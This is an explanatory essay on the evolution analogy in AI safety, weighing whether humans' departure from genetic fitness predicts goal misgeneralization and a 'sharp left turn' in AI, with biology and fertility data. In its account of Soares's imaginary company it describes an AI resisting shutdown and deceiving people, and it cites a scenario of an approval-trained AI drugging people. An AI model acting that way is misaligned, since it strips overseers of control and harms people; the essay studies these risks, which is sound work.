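# How far humans fall short of maximizing genetic fitness, and what it shows about goal misgeneralization in AI

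## The argument from evolution and the two questions it raises

In AI safety research, the argument from evolution is an inference from human history to the behaviour of future AI systems. For billions of years, natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves. Yet the humans it produced use contraception, devote their best years to careers and music, and seldom volunteer as sperm or egg donors. Some researchers conclude that a process can select strongly for one thing and still produce minds that pursue another, and they expect AI training to do the same. Others reply that most people still want children and care for the ones they have, or that AI training is too unlike natural selection for the comparison to count as evidence.

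How far people have departed from what selection favoured depends on what exactly it favoured, and biologists have a fairly precise account of that.

### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

An organism's fitness, in the simplest textbook sense, is the number of offspring it leaves to the next generation. Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, gives an example with moths in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene variant for darker wings that raises survival to 1.33% in a sooty city gives its carriers a fitness of 4. If both variants start out equally common, this difference in fitness brings the darker one to almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

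Relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, so a gene can spread through nieces and cousins as well as through direct offspring. Inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" from here on) counts both routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* defines it, in deliberately simplified form, as an individual's own reproductive output plus that of her kin, weighted by relatedness. A stricter definition counts only the relatives' offspring who exist because of her help, so that having many relatives does not by itself raise her fitness.

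The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when such help pays. In the form that the review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016) gives it, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a gene for a social behaviour when

*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the fitness cost to the helper, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. For a rare gene variant, *r* is very nearly the chance that the recipient inherited the same variant from a shared ancestor. Lecture notes from Texas Tech University derive *r* for full siblings. The helper's variant came from the mother with probability 1/2, and she passed it to the sibling with probability 1/2, so the chance of sharing it through her is 1/4. The same calculation for the father gives another 1/4, so *r* = 1/2.

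Suppose a woman raises one fewer child so that she can help her sister, who then raises three more than she could have alone. Weighted by relatedness, the benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she forgoes, so a gene that disposes people to give such help will spread. If she had helped a first cousin instead, with *r* = 1/8, the benefit would have been only 0.375, and the gene would have become rarer.

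Biologists have also put field measurements into the formula. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports on small birds that help raise other pairs' chicks. Helping reduced a bird's survival rate by 23 percentage points, a loss equivalent to 0.0287 copies of its own genome once the researchers allowed for its modest chance of breeding later. Its average relatedness to the brood was only 0.16. But broods held about nine chicks, and each chick's chance of joining the breeding population rose by about six percentage points, so the benefit exceeded the loss even after being discounted for relatedness.

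A bird does not need to know what *r* is to satisfy the rule. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) makes explicit that the rule is a mathematical condition for a trait to become more frequent in a population. A tit that tended to help the birds it grew up with could satisfy the condition just as well as one that calculated *r*.

### Why selection produces proxies

Selection acts on what organisms do, so it can favour any motive that led to the right behaviour in the ancestral environment. AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses the example of food. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but their descendants inherited a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for calories as such. Sweetness, sex and status are proxies, which are things an agent wants because they were correlated with the training objective in the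 environment that shaped the agent. The training objective is the quantity a process selects or adjusts for, which in natural selection is fitness.

For most of this history, a direct desire for fitness was not a realistic option, because an ape cannot reason from a meal to the frequency of its genes two generations later. No human could have stated the goal properly before Hamilton did, and by then hunger, lust and parental love had long been driving people to survive and reproduce. Proxies may also be the better design. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), the AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that a brain running on 20 watts achieves more with a large bundle of proxies than by calculating the fitness consequences of each act. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s, built the field on this view of the mind, summed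 up in the slogan that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers".

A proxy is useful only while it still correlates with fitness. The craving for sweetness was useful because sweet foods supplied energy, but chemists can now make sucralose, which satisfies the same craving and supplies none.

Proxies also differ in how closely they are tied to fitness, which the sugar example obscures. Sotala observes that a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, since an infant dies if adults neglect it. People also have separate desires to have children and to protect and care for them, and both are tied to fitness much more closely than a taste for sweets is. Contraception separates sex from reproduction but doesn't change these other two desires.

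### From proxies to goal misgeneralization

Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent. A system has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program scores the system's error or reward on a batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose how the system is scored, but they do not write the motives, if any, that the finished system acts on.

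An agent may fail after a distribution shift, a change between the conditions that formed it and those in which it acts. It may simply become incompetent, or it may keep its abilities but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization. A chemist who synthesizes sucralose, for example, uses great skill to satisfy a taste that no longer tracks nutrition. Goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification, in which developers score the wrong thing. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* treats the two as separate problems and assigns them to different phases. The distinction matters for the argument from evolution because, on the usual telling, fitness was an exact objective that selection applied without error, and people still came to want other things.

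### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares made it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. The core of the argument is his sixteenth point, that training hard on an exact objective does not by itself make a system represent that objective, let alone keep pursuing it. Humans do not explicitly pursue fitness, and Yudkowsky regards them as the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence.

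Yudkowsky also argues that the link between human behaviour and fitness broke late. It survived the start of farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human rise. It broke when contraception and many other technologies arrived in one burst, people began to reflect on themselves much more, and many assumptions that had held in the ancestral environment failed together. If AI development resembles this, a system could seem aligned through most of its growth in ability and become misaligned near the end. He thinks the change in conditions between training and use is hard to avoid, because developers have to train a system where its mistakes are survivable and then rely on it where they would not be.

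Skills survive a shift that goals do not, he argues, because the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals. An agent with a false picture of its surroundings makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the error. Training does not correct a goal that agrees with the training objective in every case the agent has met but disagrees elsewhere. He summarizes this as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far," where alignment means that a system pursues what its makers intend. Humans do face a correction of a sort, since people who leave no descendants pass on no genes, but it takes many generations, and humans landed on the Moon before it had brought their goals into line with genetic fitness.

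Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) shortly after Yudkowsky's list and made the comparison its "central analogy". The essay starts with apes that eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Their descendants became able to reason about fitness but did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Soares expects an AI system to go through a comparable "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which its abilities begin to work far outside the conditions of its training but its alignment does not.

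Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company. Its staff train a system in many games and simulations, teach it to let designated characters switch it off, stop it from strip-mining in Minecraft, and find that it answers moral questions as well as any others. They decide that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities leap, and it begins to resist shutdown and to deceive people when deception helps. Soares explains why the abilities generalize and the good behaviour does not much as Yudkowsky does: many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think effectively, but they leave open what goals that thinking serves. He therefore gives little weight to good behaviour before the leap, and he admits that this makes his position hard to test in advance. He also grants that human developers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could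 not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the argument for general readers. According to AI Frontiers, the book compares the sugar story to a system that developers train on human approval. Given more power over its surroundings, such a system might find that drugging people is the surest way to make them express happiness, or it might have a stranger preference that resembles human flourishing about as much as sucralose resembles sugar. In the book's online supplement, *A lot of people want kids* responds to the objection in its title. It replies that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, that most tyrants never tried to father thousands of children, and that loving one's children is not the same as caring about genes. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about fitness would eventually invent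 the equivalent of birth control for it.

These statements rest on two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Soares's 2022 essay is mainly about motive, or what people think about when they eat or mate, and he is surely right that hardly anyone thinks about gene frequencies. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight sets out the standard reading, which appeals to outcomes instead: birth rates are dropping everywhere, so evolution failed. Either can be true without the other, since a couple with nine children may never have thought about their genes.

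### A weak version and a strong one

Sotala came to think that the argument has a weak and a strong version, and he distinguished them in a reply to a reader who had defended it. In the weak version, a drive that became common because it raised fitness keeps operating after its effects on fitness have changed. So if developers train an AI to pursue a goal in one setting, they have no particular reason to expect the intended goal to survive a large enough change of setting. The AI's behaviour may drift, and there is little data yet to estimate how much.

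The strong version also makes a claim about degree. On this version, humans now do things wholly divorced from the objective that shaped them, which gives strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training until the original goal is barely recognizable in it. Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. He allows that perhaps nobody means to assert the strong version, but he had taken that message from what he read and supposed that others had too. The supplement to the 2025 book comes close to asserting it when it forecasts that AIs will pursue "a pointless shadow" of what humans would wish.

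His correspondent replied that the weak version is the only argument there is and that it suffices for a sharp left turn. Whether it does depends on how much harm a given amount of drift can do. A modest drift might be fatal in a system that could overpower everyone. In that case, though, most of the alarm comes from the premise about power, and the human example shows only that drift occurs, which one clear instance, such as contraception, is enough to establish. The strong version also requires a measurement of how far people have strayed and a reason to think we can learn something about machines from that distance.

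### How large is the shortfall, and does it transfer?

Answering one of those questions doesn't settle the other. People might ignore fitness almost completely for reasons specific to natural selection, or they might promote it rather well through a mechanism that AI training shares. Four writers who have shaped the debate combine the answers in different ways.

- Soares holds that the human shortfall is large, citing among other things how little anyone wishes to trade the enjoyment of meals for a calculation of fitness, and that AI will repeat it.
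- Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, grants a "near-total misalignment" between human values and fitness and denies that it tells us anything about AI, because natural selection and AI training work by different mechanisms.
- Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, sees no failure at all in a species that has multiplied as humans have, and so finds the analogy reassuring.
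- Sotala thinks that people have mostly kept the specific goals selection gave them, and takes this, with a warning about reasoning by analogy, as weak evidence that an AI would keep its trained values as well.

Pope and Cannell are both more hopeful about AI than Soares is, but each agrees with him on one point. Pope shares his view of the human record, and Cannell shares his willingness to draw lessons about AI from it. Soares and Cannell disagree about that record, but hardly over the facts, since both know that people use condoms and that there are billions of humans. Soares looks at what individual people are trying to do, while Cannell looks at how many copies of human genes there are.

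## Which yardstick measures the shortfall

Soares and Cannell disagree about the size of the shortfall because they use different yardsticks, each consisting of a measure and a baseline to compare it with. Biologists have a similar difficulty. Doulcier (2020) warns that two biologists with full information about a population could disagree about whether natural selection is occurring in it if they define fitness differently. According to *Evolutionary Success* (2023), rival standards of success have equal standing, so a species can succeed by one and fail by another. The choice is less open in the argument from evolution, because each yardstick suits a different question about AI.

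### Counting copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell counts copies of the genes that define human beings. He puts the total at more than 10,000 times what one would expect from a great ape species picked at random. He gives no population figures, but with about eight billion people alive, the claim holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members. Every living species of chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan has far fewer than that.

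Other measures of abundance give a similar result. *Cerebral Disconnect* (2026) puts the mass of wild land mammals at 50,000 kilograms per human before agriculture and 2.5 kilograms today. This 20,000-fold drop partly reflects the loss of wild mammals rather than human population growth, and the essay treats it as a warning. One commenter on Cannell's essay preferred total body mass, by which humans exceed every mammal except cattle. Cattle rank first because people breed them for food, so a species can be very abundant for reasons that have little to do with what its members want.

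In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that the human fitness score does reveal something about what humans want. Let *E*(*W*) be how well a state of the world *W* scores on fitness, and *B*(*W*) how well it scores on whatever human brains pursue. For about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world mainly in pursuit of *B*, and the resulting world scores extremely high on *E*. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between *B* and *E* had little net effect. He accepts that many individuals do not serve their genes at all, but points out that in many species only a small minority ever reproduce, and that selection works through many experiments, most of which fail.

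TekhneMakre, the other writer in that dialogue, who is pseudonymous, objects that the high score may be a by-product. People develop technology for many reasons, and the power it gives them lets them feed more children for a time. An ambitious species that cared mainly about music would probably show the same rise. A large *E* also doesn't show how much larger it would have been if brains had pursued *E* directly.

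Cannell also argues from the fossil and archaeological record. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find traces of species that had done so, such as the ruins of elephant cities, but as far as he knows there are none. He notes that humans could have found evidence of another lineage's failure, even though they could not have observed their own.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the record would be just as empty if human-level intelligence almost never evolved. Cannell's explanation is that misalignment is rare. A commenter instead favoured a combination of two others, that such intelligence almost never evolves and that intelligent species usually leave biology behind. The remaining evidence is a single species, humans, which has not died out so far.

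### Two imaginary genes

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not genes that simply have many copies. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Thou Art Godshatter*, that chimpanzees share 95% of a person's genes, but selection depends on shared variation within a breeding population. A gene's number of copies and its share of the population often rise together, so TekhneMakre devised a case in which they do not.

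- Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.
- Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but every copy of B makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

Suppose that without A each individual leaves one successor on average. Carriers of A leave 10% more than the non-carriers around them, but A also reduces everyone's reproduction in proportion to its share of the population, up to 30% when everybody carries it. Because this reduction affects carriers and non-carriers equally, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers still grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, A passes 99% after 97 generations. By then each individual leaves about 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 successors. If nothing else changes, a population of a million at that point dies out in a little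 over fifty generations.

Suppose gene B reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 10% but increases everyone's, by an amount that reaches 30% when all carry it. A population made up entirely of carriers would grow by 17% a generation. Yet if half the population carries B at the start, that share falls to under 1% in 44 generations, because non-carriers get the same benefit without the 10% reduction.

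Trees behave much like gene A. In a textbook example that Sotala uses, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The trunked plants take over but then shade one another, and because trunks use energy that could have gone into fruit, the average plant ends up with fewer offspring than the bushes had.

The relative measure has odd results of its own. As one of Cannell's defenders pointed out, a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten while spreading to all ten would get a perfect score. If the species died out, there would be no share left to measure. People who prefer the relative measure accept this. Gene drives, stretches of DNA that pass to more than half of a carrier's offspring, can spread very well while harming the animals that carry them, even if the species eventually dies out as a result.

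TekhneMakre also allows that when a species has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring absolute numbers. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that the focus on shares reflects how genes compete in sexual species and may not describe natural selection in general.

Whichever is right about selection in general, shares cannot measure how well humanity as a whole is doing, because the shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100% whatever people do. Shares can measure how one person or one gene is doing compared with others, and Cannell's critics use them to judge individuals.

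### Selection at several levels

Cannell replied that species replicate as well as genes, and that selection acts on both. Gene A could fail in the long run by being too successful, so selection favours larger units that have defences against such genes. Genomes do contain defences against retroviruses and transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves from place to place. A species also consists of many partly separate local populations, so a gene that ruins one of them may never reach the rest.

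The mechanism can work, at least in theory. Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each non-altruist leaves 1 + p successors, where p is the fraction of altruists in its group, and each altruist leaves 0.2 fewer. Altruists fall from 80% to 78% of the first group and from 20% to 17% of the second. But the first group grows to 164 and the second only to 116, so altruists rise from 50% to almost 53% of the combined population. For that to continue, the groups must keep mixing and re-forming with different proportions of altruists, because the proportion falls within each group.

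How much this process contributed to human minds is a separate question. TekhneMakre distinguishes "General Evolution", in which anything that copies itself well becomes more common, from "Lineage Evolution", the selection along one species' line of ancestors. TekhneMakre argues that nearly all the selection that shaped the human brain was Lineage Evolution, which favoured organisms that spread their own genes within their own populations. Some of the biological literature supports this emphasis. Nesse (1994) knew of no trait that lowers inclusive fitness while raising the fitness of the group. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat argues that group selection is a by-product of selection among individuals, and that the separate levels are only different descriptions of a single process.

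A commenter on Cannell's essay added that Cannell was choosing the target after seeing the result. If someone runs a large search, picks an extreme outcome and then claims it was the target all along, they will never find a misalignment.

The critics seem to be right about what shaped the brain. Competition between species could hardly have tuned human motives for a technological world, since that would have required many technological species to select among. Cannell falls back on the claim that the details don't matter, because humans score well on any reasonable version of the objective. That is fair if the worry is extinction, which scores zero on any count of copies, but it doesn't show whether people pursue what selection shaped them for.

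### Existence as a yardstick

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, proposed a still broader measure in 2023. She suggested that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist. This includes organisms that copy themselves, but also memorable ideas, tools that people can easily copy, and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. She grants that people who cared mainly about their genes would be using modern wealth to raise families of fifty. Still, she thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through the galaxies, despite serious risks of wrecking itself. She found it remarkable that creatures with a bundle of prehistoric urges might do something that very few things could.

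One objection is that this is group selection under another name. Selection favours individuals who drive their own group to extinction, as long as their share of the group grows in the meantime, as gene A's does. The Price equation, a standard formula for how selection changes the average value of a trait, has no term for a group's total existence.

Another objection is that survival is useful for almost any goal. A civilization devoted to art, prayer or chess would want to persist and gather resources. If humanity does reach other galaxies, that will therefore be weak evidence that selection gave people a particular aim. Applied to AI, Grace's argument supports the prediction that future systems will be good at surviving, but not that they will do what their developers wanted.

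Her proposal does expose an ambiguity, though. Suppose people one day replace their bodies with computer simulations that contain no DNA. A commenter on Cannell's essay observed that the history of life so far is what we would expect if the criterion had been copies of physical DNA molecules. It is also what we would expect if accurate simulations of DNA counted, or any other material that did the same job. The past scores the same under all these criteria, but the simulated future would score very high under some and zero under others. Cannell thinks it is obvious that the information matters and the molecule does not, but nothing that has happened so far can show that he is right.

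### Whether selection has a target at all

Sotala goes further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, and denies that natural selection was selecting people for any one thing. He imagines breeding moths to make them paler. Out of 100 moths, he lets all the pale ones breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for paleness goes from 60% to 67.5% in one generation. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each original copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Sotala optimized his moths for paleness, and these two figures, which are the variants' fitnesses, measure how strongly he favoured it. It would be strange to say that he had optimized the moths for fitness.

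*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and reaches a similar view. Under each definition, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Soot gave dark moths an advantage, and cleaner air later reversed it. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote and spread by killing their rivals. Once every survivor is immune, the toxin only wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then has no use and disappears too, leaving the population defenceless against the next strain that makes the toxin. Sotala argues that if selection favours a trait in one century and its opposite in another, humans had no constant objective to abandon.

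A commenter on his post agreed with most of the biology but not with the conclusion. The breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In a sooty city, by contrast, whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce becomes common. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to a constant objective than any colour is.

The commenter also pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Early in its training, a crude trick might beat weak opponents, and training would reinforce it. Later the opponents would learn to defend against the trick, and training would stop rewarding it, although the objective was always to win. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program whose training rewards winning for a while and then rewards losing. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, since making the toxin corresponds to the trick and leaving descendants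 corresponds to winning.

A later reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes the point by arguing that fitness could in principle be written out as an enormous conditional strategy that specifies the right behaviour for each environment. Selection would favour that strategy everywhere. Small pieces of such strategies already exist, as in animals that grow thick coats for winter and shed them in spring, but the full version does not exist because complexity has drawbacks. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* replied to the complaint that evolution has no goals by saying that gradient descent has none either but still optimizes.

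The weak version of the argument, which Sotala accepts, does not depend on a fixed target. His objection is a problem for the strong version, which requires measuring how far humans are from one. His own favourable verdict on humanity is based not on fitness but on whether people still pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children.

### One life, several scores

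Suppose a man has two children, and the average in his population is also two. Suppose also that the average is about eight in a natural-fertility population, where couples do not deliberately limit births, and that one sperm donor has fathered 550 children. The man's score is two divided by whichever of these three figures is used as the baseline.

| What the yardstick measures | Baseline | Score |
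|---|---|---|
| His genes' share of the next generation | Population average of 2 | 100% |
| Births compared with unrestricted fertility | Average of 8 | 25% |
| His use of the best option open to him | Donor with 550 | 0.4% |
| Abundance of his species, by Cannell's estimate | Typical great ape species | Over 1,000,000% |

In a population of constant size, each couple leaves on average two children who grow up to have children themselves, however many were born. If women in such a population had eight births each, about six of the eight children died young or never reproduced. A couple who raise two children to parenthood today do as well as the average couple did then, so the score of 25% does not mean that his ancestors had four times his fitness. Eight is a demanding baseline only if we combine the old birth rate with modern survival, and the shortfall then consists of children that people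 could have raised but chose not to have.

Comparing men with the donor can make the shortfall look enormous. A commenter on Sotala's post told readers that they could increase their fitness by "much more than 10,000%", while giving up almost nothing, if they stopped reading and arranged to donate sperm. The donor above has 275 times as many children as the man with two, or 27,400% more. This is the same gap that the table gives as 0.4%.

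However, only a few men at a time could reach this baseline. Every child has one father and one mother, so if all men became eager donors, no more children would be born unless women chose to have more. The average man would still have about two. The 0.4% fairly describes one man's choice while everyone else behaves as they do now, but humanity as a whole could not have done 275 times better.

Cannell rejects the donor comparison for a different reason. He argues that selection acts on a huge number of individuals, and the descendants of the most successful ones dominate later generations. In his view, judging selection by the typical person is like judging gradient descent by every parameter setting it passed through during training, when only the final one matters. He adds that AI developers will likewise keep their best systems and discard the rest. That helps only if developers can identify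 the best systems, and a system with the wrong goal may do very well on every test they run.

Counting a person's own children also leaves out her effect on how many children her relatives raise. If a childless woman's help lets her sister raise two extra children, then by Hamilton's weights she has the same inclusive fitness as a mother of one who gives no such help. The childless woman still scores zero on all three child-counting yardsticks.

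### Which yardstick answers which question about AI

Abundance, with zero as the baseline, is the right measure for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. Cannell chose his standard for this question. He defines success only as avoiding the doom scenario, and he would call a future with a few million people a partial success, even if they lived in detailed simulations. Humans clearly pass this test so far.

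But the human score comes from billions of people with different aims, whose eccentricities partly cancel out, and Cannell says this averaging is a key reason for the success. For a single AI that suddenly took over the world, he thinks the better comparison is one medieval person who gained magical power over everything. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. His estimate therefore implies a 10% to 50% risk of disaster from a sudden takeover by one system, even though he reads human history optimistically.

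Other people worry that humanity might survive but end up with a small part of the value it could have had. For this worry, the baseline has to be the best attainable outcome, as with the natural-fertility average or, for one man's choices, the donor. One commenter guessed that even a future that went well for humans would contain about 1% of the maximum possible gene-copying value, and inferred that a future shaped by AI might contain about 1% of what humans could value. Cannell mainly objected to the baseline. He replied that if the greatest possible fortune is $100 trillion, nobody would describe a person with $100 billion as a failure at being rich. Whether 1% is a good result depends on how much we care about the other 99%, which can't be determined from biology.

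None of the counts is enough to tell us what an AI would want. In the dialogue, Cannell says that the reason a person fails to reproduce is irrelevant, since dying young and choosing not to have children are just failures of different organs. That is true if we are counting copies, but the reason matters a great deal if we want to predict behaviour in new conditions. With better medicine, the person who died young might have had children, whereas the person who chose not to have any would use the extra years for something else.

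TekhneMakre came to think that humans cannot be misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense, because evolution has no aims for the long-run future. TekhneMakre instead introduced the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but tries to achieve another. To find out whether people fit this description, we have to look at what they do when other needs don't dictate their choices. Cannell mentions that Elon Musk is on course for very high fitness without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre replies that Musk is obviously not trying hard, given how many sperm donations he could make.

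People who want something other than genetic fitness may still promote it for a long time. Cannell's example is an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, which Cannell considers close enough to wanting to maximize inclusive fitness, though not quite the same. A commenter asked whether an agent that wants something closely correlated with its training objective will keep producing a lot of that objective, and thought it depends on what the two things are and how powerful the agent is. The Sumerian had few ways to help his family that did not also help his genes. An agent that can invent new technology and redesign itself has many more ways to get what it wants, and some of them may do nothing for the original objective.

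## What population records show about fertility and fitness

Contraception is the plainest example of such a technology, because it lets people keep sex and spend their time and money on something other than children. Birth records show how many children they have anyway. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if she gave birth at the current rate for each age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25 for the world, down from 3.31 in 1990. It was almost 5 in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?*

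A population with low child mortality needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman to hold its size without migration. Of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, 131 are now below that rate, and about 68% of the world's people live in them, as Space Daily reported in *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026).

Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level in 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick make this case in *Terra Incognita* (2026), which Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* summarizes. They put worldwide replacement at about 2.20 children per woman, a figure raised by higher child mortality in poor countries. The UN puts fertility in 2026 at 2.23, but they think this misses recent declines in Egypt, Mexico, the Philippines and elsewhere, and their corrected figure is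 at most 2.19. They accept that a gap of 0.01 is within measurement error. The decline is much less doubtful, since fertility is trending downward in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied.

Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. For 2025, Qazinform gives fertility rates of 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia, 1.35 for Iran and 1.51 for Mexico. India's rate is 1.9, according to IANS's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). Wealthy Singapore also recorded 0.87, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion this financial year to encourage marriage and parenthood (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low*, 2026). Somalia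 and Chad have the highest rates, at about 5.9.

Some of the decline comes from women having children later. Suppose all women had their first child at 27, and then began waiting until 30. There would be no first births for three years, and the fertility rate would fall sharply, even if each woman ended up with as many children as before. Something like this is happening in the United States. *US fertility rate fell to record low in 2025, extending long-term decline* (Anews, 2026) reports that the birth rate fell to a record low of 53.1 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 2025, and that nearly half of American women are childless at 30, compared with 18% in the 1970s. But births to women over 30 are rising, and Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that the overall drop would have been greater without this increase.

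Delayed childbearing doesn't fully explain low fertility. If it did, fertility rates would recover once women stopped delaying further. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) identifies 55 countries and territories whose rates had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

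### Fertility fell before the pill

Fertility began to fall long before the contraceptive pill, which complicates Yudkowsky's claim that human behaviour diverged from fitness when contraception and a burst of other technology arrived. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, date the first detectable decline in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand to between 1880 and 1920. In France it came at the beginning of the nineteenth century. American regulators approved the pill only in 1960, so French couples had been limiting their families for about a century and a half without it. Withdrawal, which the Book of Genesis mentions, needs no technology.

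So people could separate sex from reproduction long before they did it on this scale. That counts against the simplest evolutionary explanation, which is that selection never shaped people to choose a family size because sex led to children anyway, and then modern contraception removed the link. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) lists this explanation among several rivals. It may well describe how fertility stays low today. It also fits the second great wave of decline better than the first, since births in most of Asia and Latin America fell markedly between 1965 and 1985. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the part of the trend common to all countries peaked in 1978, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) takes as a hint that birth control worked with a lag.

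Kaplan and colleagues propose a mechanism that could have started the decline without any new contraceptive. Among foragers, all wealth is food that somebody eats. A well-fed woman who weans early conceives again sooner, so more food leads to more children without any conscious decision. Having more money or land doesn't make a woman ovulate more often. Parents also inherited a tendency to invest more in each child when skills are well rewarded, and in an economy where wages depend on schooling, more schooling keeps raising income almost without limit. Parents respond by having fewer children and spending more on each, and no physiological response offsets this.

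The recent fall in fertility does not fit part of this theory. Kaplan and colleagues expected below-replacement fertility mainly among educated people, who study for years, search long for a partner and then find they have waited too long. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, this fall has instead been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that no standard explanation fits the pattern. They suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy, but they call this speculative.

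### Could a small family be the best strategy?

Low fertility is not automatically low fitness. A parent who has fewer children can do more for each of them, and if they in turn have more children as a result, the parent may come out ahead. Let *n* be the number of children someone has and *f*(*n*) the average number that each of those children goes on to have. The number of grandchildren is then

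*n* × *f*(*n*)

Suppose the children of two-child families have 2.0 children each, and the children of four-child families, who got less of everything, have 1.5. The smaller family produces 2 × 2.0 = 4 grandchildren and the larger one 4 × 1.5 = 6. Doubling the number of children leaves fewer grandchildren only if it more than halves the number of children each child goes on to have. An intermediate family size can still be best. If each additional child keeps lowering that number by 0.25, a family of five yields 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 grandchildren, and a family of six yields 6 × 1.0 = 6.

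The idea comes from the study of birds. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack argued that selection favours the clutch size that gives parents the most young they can feed, and he tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews later work. In some species, broods of natural size produced the most surviving young. In others, parents given extra chicks raised more young, but sometimes with harm to the parents that appeared only later. Kestrels with enlarged broods, for example, had more surviving young that season but were less likely to live to breed again.

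Some researchers have applied the same reasoning to modern couples. They argue that a couple with two children instead of five can pay for education and leave a substantial inheritance, and that after a few generations the couple's rich descendants will outnumber everyone else's. If so, people in low-fertility countries would be passing on their genes rather well, and the falling birth rate would not be evidence of misalignment.

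In 1995, Kaplan and others published an early test using data on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They found no sign that the men's modest family sizes maximized fitness. But that study and a few similar ones followed only the next generation, so they could not rule out a fitness benefit in later generations.

### Four generations in Sweden

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish registers to trace the biological descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The data ran to the end of 2009. By then, essentially all of the cohort's grandchildren and some of its great-grandchildren had been born.

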